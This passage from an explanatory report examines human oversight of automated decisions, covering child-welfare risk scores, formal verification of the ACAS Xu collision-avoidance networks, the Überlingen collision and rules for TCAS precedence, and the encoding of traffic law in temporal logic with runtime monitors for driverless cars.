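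Teams that could see the score investigated the same share of families as teams that could not. Children whose teams could see it had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that was barely statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Workers looked beyond the score when choosing which children to investigate, and notes from their meetings suggest that it drew their attention to what it left out, such as a change in a family's circumstances. The researchers estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but no group in the trial let the software decide, which the law would not have allowed.

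The Colorado result doesn't show how the professionals would have treated a faulty score. An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre came closer to testing this by giving about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending recommendations from either a fair system or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. Fair advice reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in their decisions, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), which concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

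These professionals rejected nearly half of the advice, but they did not reject the discriminatory advice more often than the rest. One likely explanation is that a single biased recommendation looks like any other. A refusal of one foreign applicant might be fair, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of refusals. The Allegheny workers faced a different kind of error, which left a contradiction in the file in front of them.

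Practice may not help reviewers much. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Review of the case, review of the system

Green proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would ban systems that are untrustworthy or violate fundamental rights, regardless of human oversight. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes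 a related role, "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and review overall performance instead of individual decisions.

One argument for this is about blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was disciplined, while the people who had bought the system distanced themselves from the result. Green also points to a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. A risk score is useful only if it can change sentences, and a score that does so needs a better safeguard than a judge's discretion.

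A right to individual review also helps only those who use it. A loan applicant has to know about the right, find time to claim it and go without the loan while she waits for an answer. People who depend on welfare may be the least able to do this.

Reviewing the system also misses some errors. The committee that approves a credit model cannot know that a phone company will send one customer the wrong bill, and a review before adoption might not have caught the Allegheny fault, which arose in the live database queries. Workers looking at individual families reduced the damage from that fault, but they seem to have worked around it without noticing it, so somebody still had to check the whole system while it was running.

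There is also a moral case for individual review that doesn't depend on average results. Grant and colleagues argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration, meaning a procedure that responds to the claims each person has on it. A judge who settles bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she openly admits it. They object to the use of opaque models, not the absence of a human reviewer, but one of their examples is relevant to both. In it, a model rates everyone named Aloysius as very likely to reoffend, whatever the other evidence. The name is so rare that the rule would barely affect the model's accuracy, and a review of its overall performance would probably miss it. But if a solver computed a sufficient reason for one such defendant's score, the reason would contain only his name, and almost any reviewer would know to disregard the score.

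That example supports individual review only where the reviewer can see the reason, which the owners of opaque models often cannot supply. It also assumes that the reviewer will be ready to act on it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that this readiness depends on relationships that Article 14 neglects, between colleagues, between staff and developers, and between staff and the people they decide about. She worries that a confident score will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, so they had to talk, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams.

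Green does not want to abolish human judgement, and a country could require both kinds of review. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly does so. It requires the developer of a credit-scoring system to assess it before sale, and the lender to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe the human oversight it plans. But the developer carries out its own assessment, and no public body has to approve the lender's.

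Testing whether oversight works requires knowing which decisions were right. Grimon and Mills could use hospital records, which covered children nobody had investigated as well as those who had received a visit. A bank, however, learns only whether its approved customers repay, unless it also lends to some of the people its model rejects.

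## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a network will advise

Engineers can't safely test an aircraft collision alarm by ignoring it in flight, so they simulate encounters. A simulation covers only the encounters they choose to run. For small neural networks, a solver can also prove that the network's advice meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, which engineers call verification. Such a proof can guarantee less than it seems to, and someone still has to act on the advice within seconds.

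### A table squeezed into 45 networks

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

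Seven inputs determine the advisory: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The developers worked out a score for each advisory in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that this table was too large for certified aircraft computers, which had room for perhaps 120 megabytes. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thinned-out version with 120 million situations still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

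Julian and his co-authors first tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different best advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes and did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters. With an ordinary measure of error, a network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Penalising errors that could change the best advisory raised this to between 90 and 94%. Because the network was still not an exact copy, engineers had to establish again for the network whatever they had established about the table.

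To shorten the calculation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, and all 45 fit into 3 megabytes.

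These networks appear never to have gone into service. ACAS Xu flew on a NASA unmanned aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing its table into a network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues call the 45 networks an early prototype in *Reluplex* (2017), and Bak and Tran use the same term in the title of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). Researchers have long used the networks as test cases for verification.

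### One requirement in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the networks. The third concerns a head-on encounter: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the angle to the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and v₁ and v₂ the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second. The symbol ∧ means "and". The specification is:

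(1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800) ∧ (−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06) ∧ (ψ ≥ 3.10) ∧ (v₁ ≥ 980) ∧ (v₂ ≥ 960)

→ score(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, so the intruder is almost directly ahead. A heading of 3.10 radians is nearly half a turn, so the intruder is flying almost straight at the aircraft. Grounding is easier here than for "gun" in the school alarm, because every symbol stands for a quantity that sensors measure or a number that the network computes.

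A solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the whole first line and still gives "clear" the lowest score. If it proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many encounters in the range. If it finds one, anybody can check it by running the network.

### Two cases for every unit

The hidden units make the problem difficult. Each one adds up weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is therefore either active (its output equals the weighted sum) or inactive (its output is 0). Once each unit is set as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 units can be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

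A network with two units shows how a solver can avoid listing them. It has one input x and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The claim to prove is that y is never more than 1. Two units give four combinations:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible when | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | x ≥ 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
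| Inactive | Active | never (x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1) | – |

No case allows y above 1, which proves the claim. A solver can prove this faster, without trying the four combinations separately, by assuming that y is greater than 1. The second unit can only lower y, so ReLU(x) must be greater than 1. Then x is greater than 1, which makes both units active. But when both are active, y is exactly 1, which contradicts the assumption.

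Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, combines this kind of reasoning with trial and repair. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU rule. To check whether y can be 0.5, for example, the solver might start with x = 0 and set the first unit's output to 0.5, which breaks the rule. It repairs this by raising x to 0.5. The second unit's input is then −0.5 and its output 0, so both units satisfy the rule and x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5.

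Reluplex splits the problem only after repairing the same unit five times, assuming first that the unit is active and then that it is inactive. Each assumption narrows the possible values of other units. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the rest. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, the solver drops it, sometimes along with later guesses that had nothing to do with the contradiction. Reluplex still takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving NP-complete problems.

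Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. It answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers answered three, and two answered none.

### Proofs, counterexamples and a badly written rule

The ten real requirements were harder. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one.

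| Requirement | Networks | Proved | Counterexample | No answer in time | Hours for those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Head-on intruder: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
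| Four requirements for one network each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" again | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

The researchers later decided that the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples to the second requirement was acceptable, and that the fault was in the specification. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row showed a real error in the network. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also turned up in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The solver produced the same kind of answer in both cases, so people who knew the system had to decide whether the rule or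 the network needed correcting.

The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex rounds numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors increase confidence in the result but do not guarantee that it is correct.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Those queries include every one in the table above, even the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not finish. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

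The best tools compute a range of possible values for each unit and pass the ranges through the network on a graphics processor. In the earlier two-unit network, with x between 0 and 2, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. That range is too loose to prove that y is at most 1, so the tool cuts the range of x in half. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0, and y is at most 1. For x between 1 and 2, plain ranges are still too loose, but a tool that also tracks each output as a formula in x finds that y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that y is at most 1 for all x between 0 and 2.

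An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. How far beyond this size the tools can go depends on the question as well as the network. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 queries within 100 seconds each. These queries asked only whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label, but the tool's own team had supplied them and had already removed the easiest. On image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, the two best tools settled 20 of 21 queries. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool's overall score implies that it settled at least some of the 18 queries on it. Current language models are far larger than any of these networks.

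A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a tool still in development had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network, but they have no such test for a claimed proof. They eventually want tools to supply proofs that can be checked independently. This would be particularly useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which had no wrong answers but which its makers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

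### Good advice and a collision all the same

The head-on requirement holds for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but it does little to prevent a collision. Two aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close at 1,940 feet per second, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. A strong turn in that time would move the aircraft about 20 feet sideways, and a near mid-air collision is usually defined as passing within 500 feet. A network that first advised a turn at that distance would meet the specification and still leave the aircraft in serious danger.

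Requirements like this one are "open-loop", meaning that they describe one run of one network. Whether an encounter ends safely depends on the "closed loop", the long series of advisories and how the aircraft moves after each one. Katz and colleagues suggested checking next whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe by working backwards from every possible near-collision. They sort the near-collisions into small cells by position, speed and heading, and for each cell they calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, to see whether the advice would have led into the cell. If so, they go back another second. If they get back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they have found a complete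 route from a normal start to a near-collision. If every route ends before that point, the system is safe. Rounding makes the check possible because it leaves a finite number of inputs to run, whatever the size of the network. It also means that a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way.

Bak and Tran made the problem as easy as they could by assuming that sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The proof still failed, and they then made the grid finer until they found near-collisions that also happened with the original networks without rounding. The proof for the rounded system did succeed when they set tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

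*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs of safety for two other systems, both simplified and based on early versions of ACAS X. Those proofs do not apply to the 45 prototype networks, which are different functions.

By 2026 general verification tools could answer some closed-loop questions too. For one set of queries in the competition, engineers had merged a controller, the physics of the system it controls and a second network, which marks states as safe, into one network. A tool then had to check whether every state marked safe respects the limits and leads only to other states marked safe. If that holds, a system that starts in a state marked safe can never break the limits. Three tools settled all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. However, the systems had only two to six variables, and none included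 a person deciding whether to follow the network's advice.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigators (BFU), and everyone on both aircraft, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

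Both aircraft had working TCAS, which instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), written before investigators had finished examining the recorders, describes what happened next. Within seconds of the first advisory, the Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend because of crossing traffic. They did not reply, and 14 seconds later the controller repeated the order. This time they acknowledged it and descended. The Boeing was already descending, as TCAS had instructed, and 31 seconds later the aircraft collided at 35,400 feet.

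The Tupolev's crew had broken no clear rule. Albright (2012), in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American regulations instructed pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while international regulations did not address the conflict. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. The investigators also faulted Skyguide, the controller's employer, for its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

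Two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had already nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS advisory. By Albright's account, they missed each other by 35 feet. Japanese investigators asked for a clear international rule in their report on that incident, which came out eleven days after Überlingen, and the German investigators made the same request. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its regulations so that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

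This rule makes sense even if TCAS's instructions are no better than the controller's, because both crews need to follow the same source. The controller's order would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would have worked if the Tupolev had climbed. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. TCAS is the better choice for both crews because it gives them matching instructions at about the same time, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew and then the other. Any crew that uses its own judgment at that moment makes the other crew's correct response dangerous.

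### Telling a person not to override

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. People are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they do not practise, yet taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation. The best automatic systems, which rarely fail, may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

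A TCAS advisory is close to the extreme case. The crew has seconds, cannot recalculate the geometry, and cannot know what the other crew is about to do, so asking them to evaluate the advice would make them responsible for a judgment they have no means of making. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators as saying that the design of TCAS allows for only one procedure after an advisory, "to follow the generated RA" (resolution advisory). The pilot carries out a decision that has already been made, although by the usual test a human is still in the loop, because the aircraft doesn't climb until a pilot makes it climb.

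The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were in nearly the opposite position from pilots. They had time to hear the allegation and open the original records, and a family's outcome did not depend on another office blindly following the same score. Forbidding them to override it would have made the tool's errors worse. An instruction not to override seems justified when the person has no time to check, has no relevant information that the machine lacks, and would endanger others by acting unpredictably. The case for it weakens if any of these conditions is missing. Even in the cockpit, an exception makes sense when the pilot can see an aircraft that TCAS can't detect, such as a light aircraft without a working transponder (the radio device TCAS relies on to detect others).

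The mathematical analysis gives another reason to require pilots to follow advisories. Bak and Tran's analysis assumes that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. A proof based on this assumption would not cover encounters in which a pilot hesitates or turns the other way. To cover those, engineers would have to model late and wrong responses, which would add many more possible paths to check.

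But the same assumption means that a system should meet a higher standard of evidence before anyone orders pilots to follow it. In every near-collision that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft followed the networks' advice exactly, so a remote pilot under strict orders to comply would have flown into the same near-collisions.

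## Driverless cars: traffic law written in logic, and remote staff

A driverless taxi has no crew to carry out a collision system's advice, as an airliner does, so it has to find a lawful path by itself. The person who can help it may be far away, looking at the street through the car's cameras. Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, who can judge what a "sufficient" distance is, so engineers are rewriting parts of that law in logic that a program can use to check the car's plans while it drives.

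### Keeping a safe distance

German traffic law generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey attempts to make such laws machine-readable. Two of the projects they describe express German motorway rules, including the safe-distance rule, in temporal logic.

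The law gives no number of metres, so an engineer has to derive one. In a simple version, the car behind first travels on for its reaction time t and then brakes, while the vehicle ahead brakes at once. The required gap is

v × t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here v and u are the speeds of the car behind and the vehicle ahead, and a and b are how hard each can brake. If both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel out, and a reaction time of one second gives a required gap of 25 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the car behind at only 8, the required gap rises to about 33 metres. The statute specifies none of these values, but whether a car 30 metres behind is breaking the law depends on them.

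Signal temporal logic (STL) suits rules like this because it compares measured quantities with limits and adds a time window to G ("always") and F ("eventually"), the operators in the Kenwood rule. With the window [0,2], G covers every moment of the next two seconds, and F requires only one of them. The Kenwood rule had no such deadline for sending the police. For the car, the rule is:

G[0,2] (gap ≥ 25)

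STL also gives each formula a robustness score, which measures the margin by which the car keeps or breaks the rule. In a simplified example, the car measures the gap once a second and the required gap stays at 25 metres, although in practice it changes with speed.

| Time | Gap | Gap − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32 m | +7 |
| After 1 second | 28 m | +3 |
| After 2 seconds | 24 m | −1 |

"Always" takes the lowest value in the window, so the score is −1. The minus sign means the car breaks the rule, and the 1 means it is a metre too close at the worst moment. "Eventually" takes the highest value, here +7. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

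Taking the lowest value ignores how long a violation lasts, so a car that is a metre too close for one second gets the same score as one that is a metre too close for ten minutes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem when a car swerves out of its lane. Two paths that stray equally far over the line get the same score even if only one of them returns to the lane. The paper adds a term for how long the violation lasts, with a weight that engineers choose.

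### When another car cuts in

The formula above penalises the wrong driver when another car cuts into the gap. Suppose a car cuts in after the first measurement, so that the gaps, second by second, are 32, 12, 16, 20, 23 and 26 metres. The rule gives the car behind a score of −13, although it did nothing wrong and is already dropping back.

An exception needs an operator that looks into the past. O, "once", means that something happened at some point in a window before now:

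G (¬O[0,3] cut-in → gap ≥ 25)

The gap must be at least 25 metres unless a car has cut in within the last three seconds. This exception excludes four of the six measurements, leaving 32 and 26 metres. The smaller gap is 1 metre above the minimum, so the score is +1.

The exception has loopholes. It allows the car to speed up towards the newcomer during those three seconds. In dense traffic, where somebody cuts in every three seconds, the rule never applies at all. An engineer could add a duty to recover:

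G (cut-in → F[0,4] gap ≥ 25)

The car must now restore the gap within four seconds, which it does in the example. But a short deadline could force it to brake so sharply that the car behind hits it. Someone has to choose the deadline, just as someone had to choose the braking strength.

### Vague words and rules that conflict

Robustness scores help with words such as "sufficient" because they measure how far a car is from breaking a rule, or how badly it has broken it, rather than only whether it has. Halder and colleagues also group violations into bands, so breaking a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same, while breaking it by 10 km/h counts as much worse. The scores do not set the threshold for "sufficient". In one project in the survey by Manas and colleagues, legal experts check that any limit the engineers introduce is defensible.

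Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, the car must either stop making progress or cross the lane boundary. Engineers then rank the rules and look for the path that breaks them least, an approach called minimum violation. The ranked list is called a rulebook. Halder and colleagues rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, and compare five paths. The numbers are bands of violation, with 0 for none.

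| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overtakes and does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Goes furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps to the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The program compares paths by the collision column first, then uses the progress column to break ties, and the lane column if paths still tie. It chooses the path that overtakes and returns to its lane. Without the bands, it would probably have chosen the path that goes furthest and never returns to its lane, because that path does slightly better on progress. A common alternative adds up the violations with a weight for each rule, but Halder and colleagues point out that suitable weights vary a lot between situations.

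Ranking the rules also means taking a position on the law. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) collected 20 rules that German courts have drawn from one road marking, the solid white line. One forbids crossing the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left. A car that ranks progress above staying in its lane would break this rule, unless a higher-ranked rule covered the solid line. Another of the 20 rules allows crossing "only in exceptional cases" but doesn't list them.

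The people who choose the rankings and limits strongly influence how the car behaves, although none of them is present when it drives. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, use the phrase "human before the loop" for people who shape a system during its design and governance. They favour cars that combine learned models with explicit symbolic goals, partly because people can inspect and change the goals.

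### Language models as translators of traffic law

Writing all of this by hand is slow, and laws change. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, to translate their 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language based on facts and rules. They checked by hand whether each program ran and meant the same as the original rule. With 19 worked examples, the model got 12 of the 20 right from ordinary wording and 11 from a restricted form of English. It got 15 right with a longer prompt that had no examples but told it to list who must do what, then describe the scene with its unstated facts, and only then write the code.

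The longer prompt corrected four rules that the model had got wrong from ordinary wording, but introduced an error in one that it had got right. This difference is small enough to be chance. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. The model turned vague terms into conditions without numbers, such as "safe_distance". It tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It captured many exceptions that begin with "unless", but did not reliably record which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

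A translator also has to know when a law applies. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and listed 227 features of a road scene, such as "T-intersection". They asked a small language model which features each provision concerns. The model found 96% of the relevant features, but only 19% of the features it named were relevant. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added intersections and pedestrian crossings. After the researchers trained a short extra input for each feature, the model found 95% of the relevant features, and 76% of those it named were relevant.

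They also had the model write out what a car must and must not do in 896 kinds of scene, and compared its output with requirements that people had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the best result of the other methods they tried. Overlap in wording is a weak test of legal accuracy, because a requirement that gives a speed limit of 50 km/h where the law sets 30 would score almost as high as a correct one.

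### Monitors and shields

A rule in logic can check a learned planner while the car is moving. A runtime monitor checks each action against a specification, and a shield also replaces any action that would break it. Suppose the gap is 28 metres and the planner proposes holding the car's speed. The monitor predicts a gap of 24 metres one second later, which scores −1 and breaks the rule. Gentle braking would leave 26 metres and hard braking 31, so a shield that changes the plan as little as possible would choose gentle braking.

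The shield works with a planner of any size because it checks only the proposed action, whereas the proofs about collision-avoidance networks had to cover the whole network. But the shield depends on accurate predictions. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the engineers assumed, an action that passed the check can still end in a crash.

A simpler filter removes options before the planner chooses. Manas and colleagues describe a system that looks up the traffic regulations for the car's location. If overtaking is illegal there, it disables lane changes for overtaking.

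Jian and colleagues installed their monitor in cars at a national competition in China and tested 20 driving systems from research institutions in 15 situations. The cars drove on real roads, and software added virtual traffic around them. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on marked crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally, such as double solid yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The researchers suggest that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and do not represent who has priority.

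The virtual traffic made the monitor's job easier because the software that created the vehicles also gave the monitor their positions. In ordinary traffic the monitor has to rely on what the car perceives. If the true gap is 24 metres and the sensors measure 28, the monitor computes a score of +3 and lets the car continue. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead, the monitor has no gap to measure and cannot apply the rule. Manas and colleagues also warn that small changes to an image can make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, in which case the monitor would enforce the wrong rule.

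Engineers can allow for some of these errors. If the sensors can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the monitor can enforce 28 metres where the law requires 25. For labels, a method called conformal prediction gives a set that contains the true label with a chosen probability, so a shield could allow only actions that are lawful for every label in the set. In tests on driving data, knowledge about which labels can occur together made these sets up to 80% smaller, which would leave the car more actions to choose from. These methods don't help with an object that the car has not noticed. A monitor with separate sensors might catch some of those objects, but it could miss them for the same reasons, such as fog or a parked lorry.

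### Sixty-two people check the rules

All these designs assume that somebody can look at a formula and notice that it is wrong. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in work on temporal logic that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that formulas make systems understandable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, and only three cited social science research to support it.

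The researchers, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran their own experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The task involved a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players.

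Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification for blue's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey it or some plans that obeyed it could lose. In an invented example, "always avoid the red players and eventually reach the flag" is inadequate because blue can obey it without ever bringing the flag home.

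After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications drawn at random from 60. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants earned $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer could earn another $25.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were adequate, so someone who always answered "valid" would have got about 15 right, slightly more than the average participant.

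People did lean towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were right when the specification was adequate, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan. The equivalent mistake with a driverless car would be to approve the cut-in exception after imagining only a polite driver on an empty motorway.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no reliable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their mistakes. Longer and more deeply nested formulas were not reliably harder either, although all of them were short (17 to 49 symbols). People who knew formal methods tended to score higher. They were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and equally so when they were right.

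The experiment is limited because everyone was new to the task, the group with relevant training was small, and the only penalty for a wrong answer was a missed payment. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the 45% would carry over to real robots. The task was also harder than reading a formula, since people had to consider every plan that the formula allows. In an earlier study by other researchers, students and researchers who knew temporal logic only had to say whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better, but they also leaned towards answering "yes".

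A defender of formal specifications could also argue that a solver should do this task instead of people, because a solver doesn't stop at the first plan that wins and can search for one that obeys the specification and loses. That is a good reason to use solvers, but a solver needs a formula for "blue wins". That formula is easy to write for a game. On a road, the equivalent is a definition of lawful and safe driving, and a person has to judge whether the definition is right.

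Halder and colleagues acknowledge that user studies have questioned how readable STL is, but reply that in engineering practice experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. Somebody still has to approve the formulas that software derives. The experiment suggests that experts are better at this than other people, but that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

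### Asking people easier questions

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes an attempt to improve people's checking with active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work on problems themselves. The logic was still tricky, in the words of the full title, "even when showing your work".

Other researchers have changed what they ask people to do. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to ask temporal-logic questions about a software agent's behaviour. They understood the answers, although some struggled with parts of the interface at first. This result doesn't contradict the experiment with the flags, because finding an example of a behaviour is easier than judging whether a rule covers every case. *Automatic Translation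 of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends software that draws a formula as a timeline, because a language model's written explanation may not be enough for a non-expert developer.

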